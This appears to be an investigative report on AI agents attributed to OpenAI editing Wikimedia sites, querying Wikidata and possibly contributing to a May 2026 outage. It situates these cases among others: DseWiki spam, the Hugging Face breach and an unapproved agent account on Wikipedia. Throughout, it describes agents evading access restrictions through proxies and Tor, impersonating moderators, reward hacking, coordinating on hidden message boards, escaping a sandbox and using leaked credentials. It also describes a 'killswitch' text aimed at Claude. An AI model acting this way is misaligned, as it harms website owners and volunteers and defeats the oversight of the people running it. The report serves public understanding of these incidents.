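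After a successful trial, the group approves the task and the account normally receives a "bot flag", which lets volunteers filter its edits out of the list of recent changes. The approval covers only the requested task, so the operator has to apply again for any other task. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its approval.

Bots go through this procedure, even on a website that anyone can edit, because they work quickly. A bot that misapplies a rule can spoil thousands of pages overnight, while a person making the same mistake may spoil a few before someone steps in. The trial is meant to catch such mistakes while they are still easy to undo.

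The policy has long exempted bots that edit only their own or their operator's user pages and cause no disruption. Personal sandboxes are user pages, so any test edits the agents made in personal sandboxes on English Wikipedia might not have needed approval. The exemption does not cover the shared sandbox or a tool's configuration. Deckelmann's complaint that nobody sought approval is therefore strongest for the few edits that worried her most.

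The process also assumes that somebody has decided to run a bot on Wikipedia. A researcher who asks an agent to find a statistic may have no such plan, so nobody requests approval for an edit the agent decides to make partway through the task. This could explain why there was no request, but it is a poor excuse, because a company can block its agents from saving edits on wikis if it doesn't intend them to edit, or apply for approval as other bot operators do if it does.

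### The TomWikiAssist case

Earlier in 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers had dealt with an AI agent whose operator they could identify. The agent, Tom, contributed to articles through the account TomWikiAssist. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the company Covexent, created Tom to edit and write about topics it chose itself, according to CyberPings' *Wikipedia AI Agent Ban Sparks Concerns Over Bot Behavior*, an AI-assisted summary of a post by the security company Malwarebytes. Volunteers blocked the account indefinitely for running as a bot without approval.

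One editor also tried to stop the agent with a "killswitch", a piece of text meant to make Anthropic's language model Claude refuse to continue. It didn't work, according to Particle News's summary of posts that the agent published after the block. Such text would be an unreliable defence even if it had worked on Tom, because it depends on knowing which model an agent uses and on the agent reading it.

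The agent protested against the block in posts on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The posts attracted attention because they looked like the complaints of an aggrieved contributor. But Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, and Gizmodo concluded that the agent was putting on a show of personhood at its owner's urging. His admission doesn't establish who chose the wording, but it makes the posts weak evidence that an agent will protest against a ban unprompted.

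Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the killswitch and to the editors' efforts to find out who was operating the agent. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the bot policy, under which an operator is supposed to provide that information before the bot starts work.

Tom lacked approval but was fairly easy to deal with. It edited articles, where other editors were likely to see its work, it used an account that they could block, and Jacobs answered questions about it in public. Most of the edits that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes, where few people look, so the Foundation's staff had to search for them. No operator came forward to explain those edits.

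Blocking might also be less effective against such agents. Jacobs had set Tom up to work on Wikipedia, so blocking its account kept it from doing what it was set up to do. An agent that edits a wiki to reach some other goal can try a different website, and blocking its account doesn't stop other agents with similar tasks.

### English Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia also restricts what people may write with the help of AI. Its editors had spent much of 2025 dealing with AI-generated drafts, which Data Phoenix describes as ranging from gibberish to plausible text with invented claims. They had also objected to an experiment that would have shown AI-generated summaries at the top of articles to readers who opted in, and the experiment was soon on hold.

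In August 2025, editors gained the power to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for "speedy deletion", as Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* recounts. Speedy deletion skips the usual discussion among editors, which normally lasts a week. The community later adopted a guideline against generating new articles with language models. By then it also prohibited AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia.

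In the first half of 2025, Wiki Education's staff saw more and more contributions with typical signs of AI-written text, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily tidy up those features. The staff did not object to AI-written text as such; they were more concerned about whether it was accurate. Checking that takes much longer, because someone has to open each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it, while a model can produce the sentence in seconds. This difference in effort is a good argument for a general rule, even though some AI-written text is correct.

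On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions. Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing and to help with translation.

The ban has little bearing on the edits that Wikimedia reported in October, because testing a sandbox or changing a tool's settings adds no text to an article. The bot policy is more relevant to them. An agent that writes articles, as Tom did, is now subject to both rules. The ban seems to allow an agent to do other work, such as repairing broken links, if its operator can get approval from the Bot Approvals Group.

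According to Particle News, the Foundation said after the Tom case that volunteers set the editorial rules and that the community was still refining how to detect agents and enforce limits on them. Each wiki's community decides what to accept from AI, so English Wikipedia's ban does not apply to other language editions, Wikidata or Wikimedia Commons.

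## How the activity was traced to OpenAI, and whether it caused the outage

Nobody declared the agents that edited Wikimedia's wikis and queried its database, so the Foundation had to work out who operated them from the traces they left, which security researchers call attribution. Attribution alone doesn't establish what caused the May outage. Even if OpenAI operated all of these agents, they could have sent their queries in other months and had no part in the outage.

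### Network addresses

Every request to a website comes from an IP address, and public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses. A sender can't easily fake its address, because the website's reply would go to somebody else. OpenAI also publishes the addresses its web-fetching services use, so a request from one of them almost certainly came from OpenAI's systems.

The traffic need not have come from a rogue agent. When someone asks ChatGPT about a Wikipedia article, OpenAI's servers may fetch the page to answer, so ordinary use of ChatGPT can also send Wikimedia requests from OpenAI.

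AI companies also run many of their programs on rented computers. On the German wiki, for example, 98.5% of the suspected agent edits came from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Azure has many other customers, so an Azure address alone is weak evidence that an edit came from OpenAI.

An Azure address is weak evidence that a program is OpenAI's, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 1,000 unidentified programs visit a website, and 10 of them are OpenAI's. All 10 use Azure, and so do 10% of the other 990, which is 99 programs. Only 10 of the 109 programs with Azure addresses are OpenAI's, so an Azure address raises the chance that a program is OpenAI's from 1% to about 9%.

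Agents can also hide their addresses. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes how some agents on the German wiki used Tor, which conceals a user's address by relaying traffic through other computers. When an agent fetches a page through a proxy, the website's logs show only the proxy's address. A count based on addresses could therefore include traffic from ordinary ChatGPT users and still miss some of the rogue agents.

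### Labels and account names

The User-Agent string is much easier to fake than an IP address. OpenAI's service for fetching pages on behalf of ChatGPT's users labels its requests "ChatGPT-User", but any programmer can put the same label on a scraper's requests. They might do so because some websites allow OpenAI's services but block unknown scrapers. The label is good evidence only when the request also comes from one of OpenAI's IP addresses.

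A request without a label identifying it as an agent's may still have come from an agent. According to collusion.wiki, agents on the German wiki installed Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. A request from Chromium normally carries the same kind of label as a request from a person's browser.

Account names are no more reliable, because whoever creates an account can choose any name. Agents on the German wiki used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have chosen the same names. The agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so their names were not always truthful. An agent may also name the wrong company by mistake, because language models learn from text that includes the output of other companies' models, and they sometimes misstate who made them.

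### Task text

Agents sometimes write down the question they are working on, which can be better evidence than a name or an address. According to collusion.wiki, agents on the German wiki saved answers to tasks that involved looking things up on the web. If the same very specific question appears on two websites within a few weeks, the same group of agents was probably using both.

Such a match is hard to forge if the matching edit dates from before 4 September, when researchers published the German wiki's messages. After that, anyone could have copied the questions onto another website, but few people knew about the messages in May or June. Investigators can check the edit's date in the wiki's page history.

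A match can still point to the wrong company. AI companies buy training tasks from outside suppliers and use some of the same public test questions, so agents from two companies could be looking for the same figure. Also, if the researchers had been wrong about whose agents were on the German wiki, anyone who matched new activity to those agents would have been wrong too. OpenAI has since acknowledged those agents, so that mistake is unlikely.

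### What Wikimedia relied on

The Foundation traced the activity to OpenAI using its own investigation and research by METR, Transluce and "Ruby Hack", according to Novaknown. These groups' best-known work on the subject concerns systems outside Wikimedia, but it would have given Wikimedia's staff descriptions of OpenAI's agents to compare with their own logs.

The METR research is probably *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the July attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had already confirmed that its models were behind the attack, so the agents' origin was not in doubt.

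The report is therefore a reliable description of how some of OpenAI's agents behaved, but it does not show that they were on Wikidata in May. Januschewsky, citing The New York Times, writes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack. The researchers who studied the German wiki also thought that the agents there were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The agents on Wikimedia's sites could have belonged to either group or to a third.

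Transluce, a non-profit research lab, covered a longer period in its report *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Urlquery.net is a security service that opens a web address for its users and reports what it finds there. Agents used it to get around restrictions on their internet access, much as they tried to use Wikimedia's citation tool and Etherpad. The researchers found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents, and linked "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Wikimedia may have used this report or other work by Transluce.

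"Ruby Hack" probably refers to a website about an attack on RubyGems, the public library of code packages for the programming language Ruby. Cable and colleagues link to a site with nearly that name when they mention the attack. Muncaster links to a story about the same attack when describing the reports that prompted Wikimedia's investigation.

The Foundation attributed some of the activity to OpenAI more firmly than the rest. In a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, it confirmed finding "some activity by these 'rogue' OpenAI agents". It wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents behind the edits, the attempts on Etherpad and the traffic, and that OpenAI "likely" operated the agents that took notes in Etherpad.

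Tracing the activity requires some caution because different activities leave different amounts of evidence. An edit or a note contains text that investigators can compare with known tasks. A request for a page may leave little more than an address, a label and a time. A query to the query service falls in between, because its text can reveal what an agent was looking for.

It is also unclear how the Foundation arrived at "hundreds of thousands" of queries. If it counted everything from OpenAI's published addresses, the total could include requests made for ordinary ChatGPT users. If it counted only queries that matched known tasks, it probably missed many.

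The attribution is still probably right, at least for a good part of the activity. Other researchers had found OpenAI's agents looking for proxies in the same months. OpenAI also agreed to analyse Wikimedia's findings with the Foundation, and did not deny that the agents were its own. The lack of a denial is only modest evidence, since OpenAI may not have finished checking.

### Were the agents active during the outage?

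Agents attributed to OpenAI were active on other websites before, during and after the outage. Cable and colleagues dated the RubyGems attack to between 5 May and 18 June, and found agents sending complex traffic through the security service from 6 March. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, had studied the period from March to 20 September and found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites.

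This overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the agents were active throughout the spring and summer, they would have been active during any four-day outage in those months, whether or not they caused it. The RubyGems attack began only two days before the outage, but the query service was having about one incident a week, so an attack on another website was quite likely to begin within a few days of an incident by chance.

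Januschewsky notes that the outage took place in the same month when, by OpenAI's account, its agents began to misbehave. He adds that this does not prove a connection, and a shared month is too broad a match to settle the question. He dates the outage to 13 May, probably because that date is in the title of Wikimedia's incident report, but the outage had ended on 11 May.

### How much load the queries could have added

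The Foundation gave a rough number of queries, but the press accounts of its statement do not include when the queries arrived or how long they took. Both matter more than the exact number, because the average number of queries running at once equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes (Little's law).

Take 300,000 as an illustrative value for "hundreds of thousands", and suppose that each query runs for 60 seconds, the longest the service allows. The outage lasted 94 hours and 40 minutes, or 340,800 seconds. If all the queries arrived during the outage, the calculation is:

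300,000 ÷ 340,800 seconds ≈ 0.88 queries per second

0.88 × 60 seconds ≈ 53 queries running at once

If the same 300,000 queries were spread evenly over 180 days, roughly the period in which researchers have found OpenAI's agents on other websites, they would arrive at about 0.019 per second. On average, about one would be running at any time, and about 6,600 would fall within the outage.

Sixty seconds is an extreme assumption, since many queries finish in a fraction of a second. Shorter queries reduce the load in proportion:

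| Time each query takes | Running at once if all 300,000 arrived during the outage | Running at once if spread over 180 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 1 second | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 10 seconds | 9 | 0.2 |
| 60 seconds | 53 | 1.2 |

The choice of 300,000 queries matters less. If each query took 60 seconds and all of them ran during the outage, about 35 would run at once with 200,000 queries and about 158 with 900,000. If the queries were spread over 180 days instead, these figures would be about 46 times smaller.

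Divided among the six servers that ended up with the oldest data, 53 queries would come to about nine each. Nine long queries could push a busy server over its limit, but a server with plenty of spare capacity might handle them. A single extra query across the whole group would be very unlikely to matter.

The agents may also have sent their queries in bursts, which an average would not show. If they had sent all 300,000 in one day, about 208 would have been running at once that day and none afterwards. A burst like that could have started the outage on Thursday, but the servers were still overloaded on Monday, so the agents would have had to keep querying for four days to account for the whole outage.

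The agents would also have had to get past the service's throttle, which allows each client enough processing time to keep about one long query running continuously. To run 53 at once, they would have had to look like at least 53 clients. A group of agents on many rented machines could plausibly do that, but so could a scraper that switches between addresses.

### The scraper that the engineers missed

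The most important traffic to identify is the scraper that Wikimedia's engineers found and restricted on Monday 11 May, just before the service recovered. If it was one of OpenAI's agents, or a program the agents had written, the case for a link between the agents and the outage would be strong. Novaknown notes that Wikimedia has not said whether it was.

Some of what the engineers wrote fits a group of agents, since many agents that each send a few demanding queries could be hard to spot in a small sample of traffic. But a single rule was enough to restrict the scraper, so its requests must have had something in common. That fits an ordinary scraper repeating one pattern better than it fits improvising agents, which would probably write different queries. Agents are still possible, because copies running on identical machines could share a label or some other technical detail.

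The engineers did not mention OpenAI on Wikimedia Phabricator, but that is hardly evidence in the company's favour. They were trying to restore a service, and engineers can block a scraper without knowing who owns it. The report on the German wiki, which gave people a reason to look for OpenAI's agents, came out almost four months later.

A better reason for doubt is that the service often failed. Scrapers had taken it down in January, so an overload in May could have happened without agents. But some of the earlier incidents could also have involved agents, since the published accounts do not identify who ran the scrapers in January, and Cable and colleagues found possible agent activity from as early as November 2025. The incidents around 2022 are better evidence that the service could fail without agents.

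### OpenAI's statement about the outage

OpenAI said on 7 October that its investigation was continuing and had so far not established that its activity affected Wikimedia's operations in May, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026). RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, published the remark in Russian, so OpenAI's original wording may have been slightly different. Januschewsky cites a similar report in The Verge, an American technology site, that OpenAI had been unable to verify that its bots contributed to the outage.

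In that remark, OpenAI did not say that its agents had stayed away from the query service, or that it had ruled out an effect. How much the remark counts as evidence depends on how much OpenAI had checked by then, only two days after Wikimedia published its findings. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has said it is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Finding nothing early in a search of that size is weak evidence that the agents had no effect.

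OpenAI also could not determine from its own records alone whether its agents caused the outage. Those records might show what the agents sent, but not how busy Wikimedia's servers were when the queries arrived. A finding that the agents sent no queries between 7 and 11 May would be a much stronger defence, but the remark that RIA Novosti published does not include that claim.

### Presence, added load and cause

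People who say that OpenAI's agents caused the outage could mean that the agents were using the query service at the time, that they added to its load, or that the outage would not have happened without them. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

The Foundation found hundreds of thousands of queries that it attributes to the agents, which is fairly good evidence that they used the service at some point. It is less certain that they used it between 7 and 11 May. The Foundation's decision to mention the outage suggests that they did, since it probably would not have mentioned it if all the queries came from other months.

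If the agents sent queries that week, they added some load, because every query uses some processing time. That would be enough to make the Foundation's phrase "may have contributed" true, whether the agents ran 50 long queries day and night or a few short ones on Friday afternoon.

Whether the outage would have happened without OpenAI's agents depends on how many queries others were running. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the servers can handle 100 long queries at once. If other scrapers are running 80 and OpenAI's agents 53, the total is 133 and the service fails. The servers could have handled either group alone, so it would be unfair to blame only one of them.

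If the other scrapers are running 150 queries, the service fails with or without the agents, even though the agents account for about a quarter of the total load. If the agents run only one query at a time, they determine whether the service fails only when the other traffic has already brought the servers to the limit of their capacity.

The agents could also have prolonged an outage that others started. This would be the most likely explanation if the scraper found on Monday was OpenAI's, because the engineers had already limited other heavy users on Friday. It would still be unclear who overloaded the servers on Thursday.

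The public evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI's agents added to the load in May, but it does not show how much they added or give good reason to believe the service would have stayed up without them.

### The records that could settle the question

The Wikimedia Foundation could answer most of this from its query logs. It could use the engineers' 11 May rule to identify the traffic they restricted, then compare that traffic with the queries it later attributed to OpenAI. A large overlap would identify the missed scraper. The Foundation could also total the processing time of the attributed queries for each hour of the outage. A steep rise at about 15:10 UTC on 7 May would be strong evidence against OpenAI, while a steady load of one or two queries at a time would nearly clear it.

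Some of the data may no longer exist. Wikimedia's retention guidelines generally require it to delete or anonymise the network addresses in its logs within 90 days. For requests on 11 May, that period ended on 9 August, nearly four weeks before the report on the German wiki appeared. The engineers may have kept some of the data for their own inquiry. If not, the Foundation would have had to rely more on labels and the text of the queries.

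OpenAI's records could supply the missing evidence. A company that trains agents normally stores the commands each one runs and the responses it receives. Wikimedia could give OpenAI the text of the queries that used the most processing time during the outage, and OpenAI could search its records for them. Two programs rarely write the same long query by chance, so a few exact matches, with matching times, would show that OpenAI's agents sent some of those queries. If the stored responses also show that the agents got answers or timeouts all weekend and then began receiving refusals just as the engineers applied their rule on Monday, the agents were probably the scraper that the rule was written to stop.

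## Why OpenAI's agents were acting on outside websites

OpenAI's agents were most likely using Wikidata because the company was training or testing models on questions whose answers are on the web. Independent researchers found agents working on such a task on the German wiki DseWiki, and OpenAI has described how similar behaviour grew during its training runs. The company has not publicly explained the activity on Wikimedia's sites, so this explanation is inferred from those other cases.

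### How training sends many agents to the web

Labs often use reinforcement learning to train a model as a research assistant. The model attempts each research question many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. Questions with short factual answers suit this method because a program can check the answers. Labs also use such questions to test models, but they don't use the test scores to adjust the model.

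In a technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI said each of its agents worked on an isolated computer with a command line, a browser and Python. Some tasks came without internet access, while others let the agent open websites through a service called WebCache, where OpenAI enforced its rules centrally.

A ban on writing, like the one that the agents on DseWiki got around, does not limit how much agents read. Suppose a lab trains a model on 2,000 questions, the model attempts each one 50 times, and an attempt takes 20 web requests on average:

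2,000 × 50 × 20 = 2,000,000 requests

The numbers are invented but not unreasonably large. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from past training and testing. A few runs of this size could produce the "millions of automated requests" that Wikimedia counted, even if every agent followed its instructions.

A lab can reduce this load on websites by storing each page the first time an agent opens it. That would help less with the Wikidata Query Service, because two agents will often write the same query differently. Wikidata would also be a natural source for these agents, because a single query can return the population of every country, which is convenient for an agent that expects questions about several countries.

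### What a reward for correct answers favours

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and an agent that is short of time sends all its searches in one batch. If each search independently has a 20% chance of finding the answer, the agent's chance of success with *n* searches is 1 − 0.8^*n*. That is 20% for one search, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty.

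Attempts with twenty searches therefore score better on average than attempts with five, and training makes large batches more common. The burden on the website does not affect the score. If the grader subtracted 0.02 points for every search, the best batch size would be eleven, because a twelfth search would add less than 0.02 points. Without such a penalty, another search always helps a little.

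The same scoring can favour the use of proxies. When a website refuses a request, an agent that gives up gets 0 points, while one that obtains the page through another server may get 1. If the grader checks only the answer, a correct answer gets the same score whether or not the route was permitted. Perhaps only one attempt in a thousand uses a proxy at first, but if that attempt is also one of the few to succeed, training makes its steps more likely in later attempts.

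OpenAI found cases of this in its own training. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's investigation found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Most cases were simpler, with agents finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code.

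Faulty tasks add to the problem. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files on Google Drive although the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to make an internal service fetch outside material. OpenAI wrote that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

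According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent would often leave a note or file in an outside system for its own later use, and other agents would find it and start using the same place to collaborate. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a request for it in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. OpenAI also trains some models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit of collaborating carried over to agents without the tool.

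An agent can take all of these steps without intending to harm a website. The notes on Wikimedia's Etherpad resemble the first stage of the process OpenAI described, before other agents reply.

### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is the best-documented case of OpenAI's agents using a public website while working on ordinary research questions. Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen published a report about it on 4 September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes the task as a timed web lookup in five rounds. In each round, the agents had to find a statistic about the next state or country on a shuffled list. They had 15 minutes for the first round and 60 seconds for later ones.

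Many agents were working through the same list in the same order at different speeds, so those ahead could help those behind. One agent posted 20,369 as the figure for Nevada, and about twenty minutes later another agent got that question and answered it immediately. Agents also tried to predict which questions would come next and shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The time limit made all of this more useful because agents had less time to work out answers themselves.

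#### How the researchers found the messages

The researchers began looking for other agents on the internet after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included an old family of wiki software, a version of which DseWiki uses. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers uncovered the activity in late August. The moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and published the data.

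This method can find agents that left text in public, but it would miss agents that only read pages or sent queries, and most of the activity on Wikimedia's sites was of that kind. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of how much OpenAI's agents used the web overall.

#### Dates and counts

A moderator noticed the unwanted posts on 2 June, nine days after the agents' first successful edit, and cleaned them up. Willison recounts that the large increase began on 16 June and that activity dropped to zero on 22 June. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

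The published counts differ mainly because they cover different sites. Seetharaman and Satter reported "more than 15,000 edits" on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives a compatible figure of roughly 17,000 for the same site. The researchers' total of about 18,000 includes roughly 1,000 posts on other sites, such as PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org.

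The agents posted on DseWiki under more than 3,700 names, with an average of about four or five posts per name. The number of agents may be different, because one agent could use several names and two agents could choose the same one.

#### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

About half of the agents' names suggested a connection with OpenAI, but the wiki's logs contained better evidence of one than the names or the agents' cloud addresses. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began to browse the site as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Nobody had yet written publicly about the messages, so it is hard to see why OpenAI's staff would visit an obscure German programming wiki unless they knew about the agents.

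The researchers inferred that OpenAI had probably intervened, but the agents' task might have ended that day by coincidence, and the burst in July shows that any intervention was incomplete. The logs are no longer needed to establish whose agents they were, because OpenAI wrote on 5 September that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement.

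#### What the researchers did not know

The researchers called their account a "best-guess understanding" in a summary quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They had the agents' posts but not OpenAI's task instructions or grading program. They also acknowledged gaps in their knowledge of the agents' exact actions, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

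It is also unclear how so many agents found the same little-used wiki. Willison suggests that they may have learned to visit it during training. If attempts that used DseWiki scored well, training would have made the model more likely to visit it at the start of a new task, even without seeing any earlier message. He would like OpenAI to confirm this.

#### The effect on the wiki

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. At the height of the activity, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted around 100. The posts may have been harmless individually, but there were too many for one volunteer to handle. Some agents made backup copies after they noticed the deletions. The moderator restored the front page nine times and spent another five weeks cleaning up after the main activity stopped.

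### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had a different kind of task, which was to find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI was testing them on a set of these exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in a restricted environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through a flaw in an internal service and looked online for solutions to the exercises.

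The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 parts of its production system. They also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

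Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Difficult tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the exercises (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. This fits the idea that agents turn to forbidden methods when permitted ones keep failing. However, hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more chances to find the board.

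The reward explanation needs a qualification because, according to OpenAI's August account, most of the agents already had the correct answer before they attacked Hugging Face. They had read about ExploitGym online and reasoned that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Training can evidently produce behaviour that continues even when it earns no reward.

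Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning, and declined to join. OpenAI also repeated the exercises with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. Past rewards may make an agent more inclined to break rules, but its current instructions still matter a great deal.

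Some people defended the July agents because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. Mowshowitz and TNW both think DseWiki answers that defence, because the agents there only had to look up statistics. They are right that agents can get around restrictions without being told to hack. The type of task may still explain how far the agents went, since those on DseWiki mostly produced spam, while those in the security test broke into a company.

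An earlier episode is closer to what happened at Wikimedia, which reported months later that agents had tried to turn a citation tool into a proxy. On 26 May, agents in a different research project were allowed to access the web through WebCache. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one agent used Hugging Face's hosting service to set up a small proxy. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July breach.

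OpenAI's chronology lists that day as its earliest confirmed case of an agent writing a file to an outside platform, but the first edit on DseWiki came two days earlier. The company told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to the breach and would not have belonged in the report on it. The date therefore doesn't show when OpenAI's agents first used outside websites. Agents with permission to read could also have queried Wikidata earlier in May without escaping from anything.

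### Other affected websites

On 9 September, Reuters reported further sites with similar messages, which six sets of investigators had found. Its reporters, Satter and Seetharaman, described the behaviour there as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The same day, Nolan (2026) gave a slightly higher number than Reuters in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A day later, Axios counted at least 14, but many of those were unconfirmed or had no clear link to a particular company.

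Most of the sites were wikis that anyone could edit. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* also mentions a university's link shortener. An agent can pass on an answer through any page that stores a few words and shows them to the next visitor. Small sites may have fewer people watching for unwanted edits, which could explain why messages on them went unnoticed for months.

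For the later figure of more than 50 organisations, Asymmetric Security, the digital forensics company, counted websites whose data OpenAI's agents had accessed. The earlier searches, which found about a dozen sites, counted those where agents had left messages. The increase is therefore not evidence that the agents were spreading. An agent can take data from a site without writing anything on it, and the site's owner may never notice.

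### How the activity on Wikimedia's sites compares

The Wikimedia findings include some of both kinds of activity. The table compares them with the other cases.

| Case | Purpose | Writing | Coordination | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | Answering timed lookup questions | About 17,000 posts | Extensive, on the wiki itself | Weeks of work for a volunteer |
| Hugging Face, July | Finding solutions to a security test | Files and data sets, some of them part of the attack | Extensive, mainly on a board inside OpenAI's systems | A serious security breach |
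| A dozen or so other sites | Often unclear, though many messages resembled DseWiki's | Mostly small numbers of posts | Messages for other agents | Mostly spam |
| More than 50 organisations | Collecting data | Not part of the count | Not part of the count | Varies by site and largely unknown |
| Wikimedia | Unconfirmed, probably collecting information for tasks | Mostly sandbox tests, with a few changes to a citation tool and notes in Etherpad | None found | Staff time, and possibly a share of the load in the May outage |

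The Wikimedia case looks most similar in purpose to DseWiki and the data collection. A site full of facts is useful to an agent that has to answer factual questions.

The sandbox edits on Wikimedia resemble the two weeks of test edits that agents left elsewhere before they reached DseWiki. If both were part of the same search for a place to write, the agents may have moved on because DseWiki suited them better, or because Wikimedia's volunteers and software would soon have stopped them from posting in large numbers.

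The lack of coordination on Wikimedia's sites does not rule out coordination elsewhere by agents that used them. Agents that exchanged answers on DseWiki could have collected the underlying figures from Wikidata, and Wikimedia would have seen only separate programs requesting data.

The attempts to compromise Etherpad were more like the Hugging Face breach than spam, but they failed. The load on the query service has no close parallel in the other cases. DseWiki received more posts than a person could delete, while the query service could fail because of requests that changed nothing and that nobody had forbidden.

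### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents wrote to several outside websites and that its models broke into Hugging Face. It has also confirmed parts of the explanation that attributes this behavior to training: some tasks included web access, some were impossible by mistake, training sometimes rewarded cheating, and agents used notes as message boards. OpenAI published the evidence for these points on 26 August, before Wikimedia reported its findings, and most of it concerns the models behind the Hugging Face breach.

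OpenAI has confirmed much less about the Wikimedia case. Its published replies to the October findings did not say which models were involved, what tasks they had or whether OpenAI had allowed them to use Wikidata. Januschewsky argues that OpenAI apparently learned from outsiders what its software was doing on the open web. That would explain the lack of detail, although a company may also have legal reasons for saying little during an investigation.

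The idea that the agents were answering research questions is therefore an inference. It explains the notes about tasks, the interest in proxies and the choice of Wikidata better than it explains the millions of pages collected, many of them from Wikimedia Commons. A lookup task would sometimes need a photograph or a map, but a program gathering training data would collect them in bulk. Some of the traffic attributed to agents could have come from such a program.

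If OpenAI published even a few of the questions that led agents to Wikimedia's sites, outsiders could judge whether the number of requests was reasonable. For example, a thousand queries would be too many for a question that needs one figure from Wikidata.

### "Rogue", "misaligned" and "unintended"

The words used to describe an incident affect who seems responsible. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* makes this point about the Hugging Face breach, which some people described as OpenAI losing control of its tools and others as the work of AI "civilizations". The word "rogue" has a similar problem, because it can suggest that the agent broke away from a company that did nothing wrong.

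In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig objects that news reports exaggerate the models' agency and hide the people who train and test them. In his view, the labs deliberately build the abilities that make their models capable hackers. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, similarly told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that it was important not to blame the AI, which was merely doing what its makers had created it to do.

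Gizmodo reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has defended using the "language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for the agents because he thinks some of their behaviour makes no sense without it. This language does make the events on DseWiki much easier to follow, since one can say that an agent made backups to keep its messages from disappearing. But one can use it and still hold the company that trained the agent responsible.

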